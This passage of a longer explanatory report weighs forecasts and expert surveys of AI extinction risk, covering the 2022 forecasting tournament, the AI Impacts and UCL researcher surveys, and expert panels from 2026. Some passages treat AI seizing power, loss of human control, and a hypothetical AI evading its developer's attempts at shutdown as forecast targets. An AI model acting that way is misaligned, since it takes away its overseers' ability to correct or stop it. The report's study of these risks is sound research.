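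Survival alone therefore barely tests the claim. If A and B repeated their forecasts every decade, humanity would have to survive for about 29 decades before the evidence favoured B by 20 to 1. Humanity's survival in the years since the first prominent warnings does very little to discredit someone who gave 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the related argument that a forecaster could exaggerate small risks without anyone being able to detect it from a track record. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before F was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another common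 measure, each would still need about a hundred million.

That conclusion is too strong, because the huge number of forecasts required depends on the set-up. F and G give the same answer about every event that is more than 1% likely, so nearly all of those forecasts do not help to distinguish them. F and G also face different events, so luck obscures the remaining difference. Someone who suspected G could ask only about rare events. If G gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and those figures were right, the chance that none of the events happened would be about 5%. It would be hard to find 300 rare events that resemble extinction from AI, which is the reference class problem again.

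People can learn more by scoring forecasts of earlier events on which worried and unworried people disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record on AGI itself. Hickman gives the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. She imagines one person who puts extinction at 10% and the attack at 80%, and another who puts extinction at one in a million and the attack at 1%. The evidence would favour the worried person's view of AI by 80 to 1 if the attack happened, and the other person's by about 5 to 1 if it didn't. Either result would be much stronger evidence than a decade of survival.

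Hickman's numbers contain a mistake. Her unworried person raises the probability of extinction from one in a million to one in a thousand after the attack. But someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a one in a thousand chance if the attack happens, should have put extinction at one in 100,000 or more from the start. The mistake supports her case for using numbers, because nobody could have spotted it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

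An early event is a useful test of an extinction forecast only if it bears on extinction. An AI-enabled cyberattack on a power grid, for example, would show that someone worried about extinction was right about what AI can do, or about how badly people defend their power grids. That person might still be wrong about whether AI systems will try to take control.

### The tournament of 2022

The research proposal *Improving judgments of existential risk* called for a new kind of forecasting tournament that would hold participants accountable for short-term accuracy while also trying to advance long-term debates. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate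 short-range forecasts.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, explained their reasons in writing and revised both in teams. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for good explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to pay people, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about years after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer their predictions were.

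A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI, and months of argument changed few minds. These were the medians for AI alone, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

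| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The definition of extinction probably lowered these figures. Several teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote jungles or deserts, and if a few thousand people survived, the answer would be "no". The answer would also be "no" if AI permanently took control but left people alive, although that is the outcome Carlsmith was estimating. The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

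Even the superforecasters did not consider a 0.38% probability negligible. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

Participants who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at these predictions put the probability of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper concludes from this that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments were less worried.

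That may be so, but there are other explanations. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outdid experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another. For AI, the best fifth of the experts was five people. Knowing what others think is also different from knowing what AI will do. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that participants in future tournaments could do well at reciprocal scoring by staying close to the medians from this one.

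### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute published that September, gives the scores. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were clearly more accurate overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, small enough to be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

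Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
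| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because the four results aren't independent. Rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. Even so, a ratio of 3.7 is much larger than the ratio of 1.11 from a decade of survival.

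The experts' overall score was no better than the superforecasters' because they did worse on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. The AI experts and the climate experts both expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were right.

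The institute had hoped to find out whether accurate short-range forecasters were more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to trust the 3% estimate more or less than the 0.38% one.

One reason may be that worried and unworried people expected much the same things in the short run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most concerned about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If they and the sceptics made similar predictions for 2025, the events of that year could not show which group was right. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome cannot embarrass them for decades. The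 pattern could also reflect a sincere belief that the danger begins only once AI is much more capable.

There were also few questions. In simulations, *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) found that even 100 questions were too few to identify the better forecasters reliably, because so much depends on luck. Even if there had been a relationship, it would have been hard to interpret. *Is it so much to ask* cites a literature review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

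### Epoch AI's check of forecasts for 2025

People who worry about AI also have a track record on short-term forecasts. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI checked the forecasts that 421 people had made in a survey about AI progress in 2025. Most worked in the field or had studied it, generally for five years or less, and the organisers had recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

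| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
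| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This is a good record for a year of fast change. The FrontierMath forecast is slightly less impressive because OpenAI's o3 model reached 24% while the survey was still new. The largest miss was revenue, which even this group underestimated. The group overestimated only one of these measures, though many assume that people who fear AI exaggerate what it can do.

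The respondents did less well on questions about danger, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for those medians is 0.26, about the same as for someone who said 50% each time. The largest error was again an underestimate, the 30% for weapons. Three questions are too few to conclude much from, and a company's rating of its own product is not a measure of harm.

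Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. In this survey too, the two groups' forecasts for the next year were about equally accurate.

### From capabilities to extinction

A good record of forecasting capabilities supports the claim that someone will build very powerful systems. It also counts against people who gave extinction a low probability because they thought AI was mostly hype. The benchmark scores and revenue figures are evidence about the first two of Carlsmith's six conditions, that people can build such systems and have strong incentives to. If both were certain, his overall estimate would rise from about 5% to about 10%. Forecasts of mathematics scores provide little evidence about the other four, which are mainly about whether the systems seek power and whether people can stop them.

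A survey at the end of the tournament supports the same point. The institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. Only about two dozen experts replied, and the wording of the extinction question differed slightly between the two surveys. But it seems the groups would still have disagreed even if the superforecasters had predicted AI progress perfectly. A superforecaster who was sceptical in 2022 mainly because AGI seemed far off now has a reason to raise the estimate severalfold, though not necessarily to the experts' level.

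The same limit applies to forecasts made by AI. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the probability of catastrophes and update their estimates as news comes in. Its separate panel of human experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters. But their accuracy was measured on questions with known answers, so it is no better a guide to a probability of extinction than the superforecasters' record.

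More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 9%. Others concern spending on computer research, the share of adults in the labour force and the size of the software industry. Like the earlier questions, these are mostly about how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. A question closer to what people disagree about would be whether, by a set date, an AI system will have spent a week evading its developer's attempts to shut it down. Forecasters on each side would have to give a probability in advance, and those who expected it to happen would have to lower their estimates if the date passed without it.

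## What surveys of AI experts have found

The most quoted figure on how AI researchers see extinction risk comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Its median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In a later survey by University College London (UCL), only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The two results are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

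### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and emailed about 20,000 addresses. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for about 15 minutes of work.

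Nearly all participants answered two questions that mentioned extinction. In one, they assumed that somebody eventually builds "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other question had three versions, which Grace and colleagues assigned at random. Grace (2025) gives the wording in *FAQ*. In the broadest version, respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would one day wipe out humanity or bring about its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In another, they estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last was the broad version limited to the next 100 years.

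| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

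The mean answer to the broad version was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

The median estimate was 10% for extinction from loss of control but 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. These medians are inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The inconsistency arises mostly because people like round numbers. Few answers fell between 5% and 10%, so the median was 5% on the general question, where 47% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 10% on the loss-of-control question, where 51% did. With samples of this size, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

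The mean estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, well below the 16% for extinction or disempowerment. It should have been at least as high, since most people would count extinction as extremely bad and the question assumed that someone had already built the machines. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes probably give each one less than if they considered it alone. The figures are therefore rough, but in every version of the question a large minority or a small majority of respondents gave at least 10%.

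About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In a smaller group of 671 respondents, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% of another group wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

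Survey respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. They considered taking actions to gain power, which is central to Carlsmith's argument, the least likely. It was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

AI Impacts had asked about long-run outcomes before, and the median probability given to an extremely bad one was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT and hundreds of prominent people had signed the statement on extinction in the meantime. The 2022 survey included only two of the six venues covered in 2023, but researchers who had published in those two gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else. The publicity doesn't seem to have made AI researchers more pessimistic that year.

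Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog did not list them in January 2026. People still quote the 2023 answers, which researchers gave almost three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

When newspapers reported the results in January 2024, several AI researchers objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disagreed with having to assume that someone would build high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven of the University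 of Amsterdam answered the survey but later regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies only to the question about long-run outcomes. The three direct versions didn't include the assumption, and their medians were at least as high, so it did not produce the 5%.

Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. Respondents who were given no scenario may have imagined very different things. Grace accepts that it is unclear how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and says there is some evidence that the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

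Scientific American also raises the question of funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which have supported work on existential risk. Grace replies that this sort of research is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went to paying respondents, which was meant to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Whoever funded the survey, readers can check the wording of its questions, but they can't check who chose not to respond.

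Non-response bias is the more serious worry, since 85% of the people invited did not take part. Dietterich, a sceptic, left after seeing the questions, which shows how non-response could distort the results. In 2024 Grace gave people a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

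Grace offers several reasons to think the distortion is small. The invitation didn't mention risk, and extinction first came up on the third page. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence comes from people who had given the subject little or no thought. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about it, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

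Even so, the 5% median is sensitive to who responded. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A nine-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible. But concern would not be rare even with a much larger gap. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of everyone invited would still do so.

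Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that the survey attracted junior people because senior ones get too much email. She was right that senior people answered less often. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average. But these researchers had much the same views, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Length of experience made more difference, with 48% of people who had spent 20 or more years in their field giving that answer.

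Mitchell also pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who attend those conferences are also AI experts, and they might well have given lower estimates.

People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. The difference is much larger in an appendix table, where 71% of the first group and 34% of the second put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample, because almost nobody among the remaining 970 or so respondents could then have given a chance that high. The smaller difference is more believable. It could mean that thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or that worried people think about it more.

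### University College London's open question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) objects to asking researchers for probabilities at all. It argues that doing so treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Its survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

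The survey went to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020. It ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers were analysed made up about 4% of those invited, and more than three quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations.

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

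| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3.4% figure for existential risk a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure counts against the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But no worry reached 11%, and existential risk came close to inequality and concentration of power. A figure this low doesn't show that researchers don't care about extinction, any more than the 4.5% for bias shows that they don't care about bias.

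The size of each category also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Besides existential risk and alignment, there were separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent whose answer was counted under safety warned that AGI was approaching before anyone was ready. Together the five categories come to at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use. Combining related categories would raise the totals for other concerns too. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

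Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 10% chance this century and is almost certain that criminals will use AI for fraud next year. She might well name malicious use as her greatest worry. If every researcher answered as she did, the UCL survey would find nobody whose main worry was existential risk, but the AI Impacts median would be 10%. Conversely, if 3% of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, the UCL result would still be 3%, but the AI Impacts median would be zero.

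The AI Impacts survey contains direct evidence that the two results are compatible. In it, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh, just below bias. So researchers from the group with the 5% median also worried more about misinformation and bias than about this kind of catastrophe.

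The UCL result is still a little surprising if researchers mean their percentages seriously. Someone told that their flight had a 5% chance of crashing would name the crash as their main worry. Perhaps extinction seems too remote to worry about, or too far outside one person's control. Many people who write "5%" in a survey may also have no settled belief about the probability. The two surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither had the same people give both a probability and, in their own words, their greatest worry.

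The concerns of UCL's respondents did vary with their expectations of AGI. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 5% of that group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who agreed. This fits Bristow and colleagues' observation that much of the dispute is about whether very powerful AI will exist.

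Grace considers UCL's methods weaker than her own, citing the 4% response rate, the lack of any reported attempt to measure non-response bias, and the loss of a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only surveys whose respondents had consented, and they accept that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Like AI Impacts, they also have a position in the wider debate, and they recommend that policymakers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That recommendation may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from a list of what researchers worry about most.

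### How the surveys became headlines

According to Scientific American, headlines about the AI Impacts survey all reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines present the median answer of a widely divided group as a shared opinion, and they leave out disempowerment, which people could survive. Scientific American's own headline goes too far the other way. It says the survey exaggerates the risk, but the article reports that some researchers suspect bias and doesn't estimate how much any bias affected the results.

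UCL's survey also produced contrasting headlines. Karanam, the main person sorting the open answers, headlined her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. She is more careful in the text, where she writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group was worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. The abstract of the UCL paper says that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, but the survey didn't ask them to set priorities.

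Tech Brew (2025) used the same survey for a story about optimism, reporting that 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits. A journalist could have written a similar story about the AI Impacts survey, in which respondents also rated good outcomes as more likely than bad ones.

In an earlier survey, conducted in 2022, researchers asked people who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". As Grace and colleagues report, 327 people took part from a target population of 6,323, and 36% of them agreed. Improve the News' *Survey* gives the same 36% in its headline but says the researchers "fear" such a catastrophe. That changes the meaning, because somebody who gives it a 1% chance could call it plausible without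 fearing it. It would be just as misleading to report that 64% of researchers had ruled out catastrophe, since people can disagree that something is plausible without thinking it impossible.

### Surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a regular group of specialists called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, defined much as in the tournament as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panel members estimated this probability under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

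| Experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The question covers disasters far short of extinction but leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The 10% is therefore not comparable to the AI Impacts median of 5%, and the difference doesn't show that experts have become twice as worried.

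The figures are more useful for showing how much the experts' estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe.

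The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity, but their doubts evidently didn't extend to smaller disasters.

Combining the 2% and the 10% into one overall estimate requires knowing how likely each scenario is. An earlier survey asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert gave 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, with the rest going to a moderate scenario. The institute presented these as the chances experts gave each scenario, but Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*,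 pointed out that such a share isn't a probability. One expert may be certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario, while another thinks this only slightly more likely than not, and both will write 30%. The institute then changed its description.

Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. A panel member who expected stagnation had nothing lower to choose. Connacher Murphy, one of the institute's researchers, replied that such a person could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. Bouchard was writing in November 2025, and the objection is much weaker now because AI systems have improved.

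People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people because they work on such risks, so high estimates were to be expected. The question also covered every cause, including nuclear war.

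The summit's attendees did not agree on what disempowerment meant. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw disempowerment as most of the danger, but thought the future might not be bad even if it happened. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive. The attendees were also slightly against shifting more effort towards preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from seizing power with AI's help. So even in this group, much as in the UCL survey, assigning a high probability to disaster did not lead directly to making its prevention a priority.

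Foreign-policy specialists worry about different things. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about who will develop and govern the most advanced AI in 2035. More than 80% of the experts expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with the technology. Over 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Their main concerns included job losses, democratic decline and regulatory capture. Their answers concern institutions, which they know more about than most programmers do, and don't include an estimate of the chance of extinction.

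*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a smaller survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most respondents expected systems resembling AGI within a few years. A sizeable minority feared that people would lose control of the technology.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress and 27% said the current speed.

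If the two samples were comparable, this would be a large change of opinion. But a survey that reached mostly safety researchers could get the same result without anybody having changed their mind. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who would like a little more time for testing with people who want a worldwide ban, and only 5% of the 2023 respondents wanted progress to be much slower. The new figure is weak evidence of a shift without details of the sample, the response rate and the exact question.

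### The same question asked as a percentage and as odds

The largest effect of wording appeared in a study of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023 with the results of its tournament. The respondents were college graduates with no special knowledge of AI. When the institute asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it first gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

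An answer of 5% is 750,000 times as high as an answer of 1 in 15 million. With a world population of eight billion, the first amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 530.

Both the format and the examples changed between the questions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. People asked for a percentage tend to think in whole numbers, which makes 1% feel like the smallest answer above zero. Examples of rare events bring much smaller numbers to mind, but they may also pull answers down by suggesting that extinction belongs with risks like lightning strikes. Neither answer is obviously the respondents' true opinion, since most of them had probably never thought about the question and each format led them to a different guess.

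Grace doubts that the experiment undermines her survey. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would have written 0% or 1%, and that it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. But the college graduates gave 5% when the institute asked for a percentage. Her other arguments are better. Many AI researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of those answers meant tiny probabilities. If exposure to rare events made people lower their estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should have given the lowest numbers, but they gave somewhat higher ones. Researchers also use probabilities in their work, which may protect them from the largest errors.

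Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will overtake people depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Forecasts for the question about tasks also depended on the format of the answer. Respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

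The obvious experiment would be to ask a random half of a large sample of AI researchers for percentages and the other half for odds with examples. When Grace wrote in 2025, she knew of no one who had repeated the original study. Murphy says that the expert panel's surveys include tests of how wording affects the answers. Until someone publishes such a test on extinction, a median of 5% is much better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the possibility than that they think the chance is 5% rather than 1%.

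### What "experts think" can accurately mean

"Experts" has meant very different people in these surveys, and they have answered very different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 524 authors at two conferences (20% of those invited) | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence | Median 2% |
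| Language researchers, 2022 | 327 authors (5% of the target group) | Whether an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues (15%) | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean about 16% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints (4%) | Their one greatest worry about AI | Existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0% |
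| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people attending a summit | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | 350 foreign-policy experts | How AI governance and power will look in 2035 | Over 80% expect fragmented governance |

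None of these groups thinks extinction is more likely than not, including the safety leaders, whose median estimate was 25%. Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95% is far from typical even among people who work on the problem. But more than half of the people who answered the AI Impacts survey disagree with scientists who, like LeCun, call the chance negligible.

In October 2023, about 58% of the AI researchers who answered the survey gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds machines that outperform people at every task. "Experts say there is a 5% chance that AI will kill us all" is easier to remember but inaccurate. It leaves out the date and the condition, attributes the view to experts in general, counts only extinction, and treats 5% as a shared estimate when it was the least that 58% of respondents gave.

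Even when summarized accurately, the surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what AI will do. Researchers know how neural networks work and how quickly they have improved, which helps them judge the early steps of the argument for extinction, such as whether anyone can build very capable systems. But they have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous system, and no practice at forecasting events decades away. Dietterich doubts that most of them analyzed the risk carefully before answering, and a 16-minute survey leaves little time for that.

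Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends the survey on the narrower ground that it shows some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People had often assumed that none were, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax.

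## Why risk estimates differ between groups

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Both groups answered the same question, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. The safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave much higher estimates than either group, though their question was somewhat broader.

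There are four main explanations for the differences between groups. Worried people may be more likely to take up work on AI risk. Groups may shape their members' views through reading, jobs, friendships and money. A belief may become a sign of membership, so that a person who gives it up loses standing in the group. Or groups may reach different estimates because they start from different premises about what AI will be like. All four could apply to sceptics as well as to people who warn of extinction, and several could operate at once.

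### Selection

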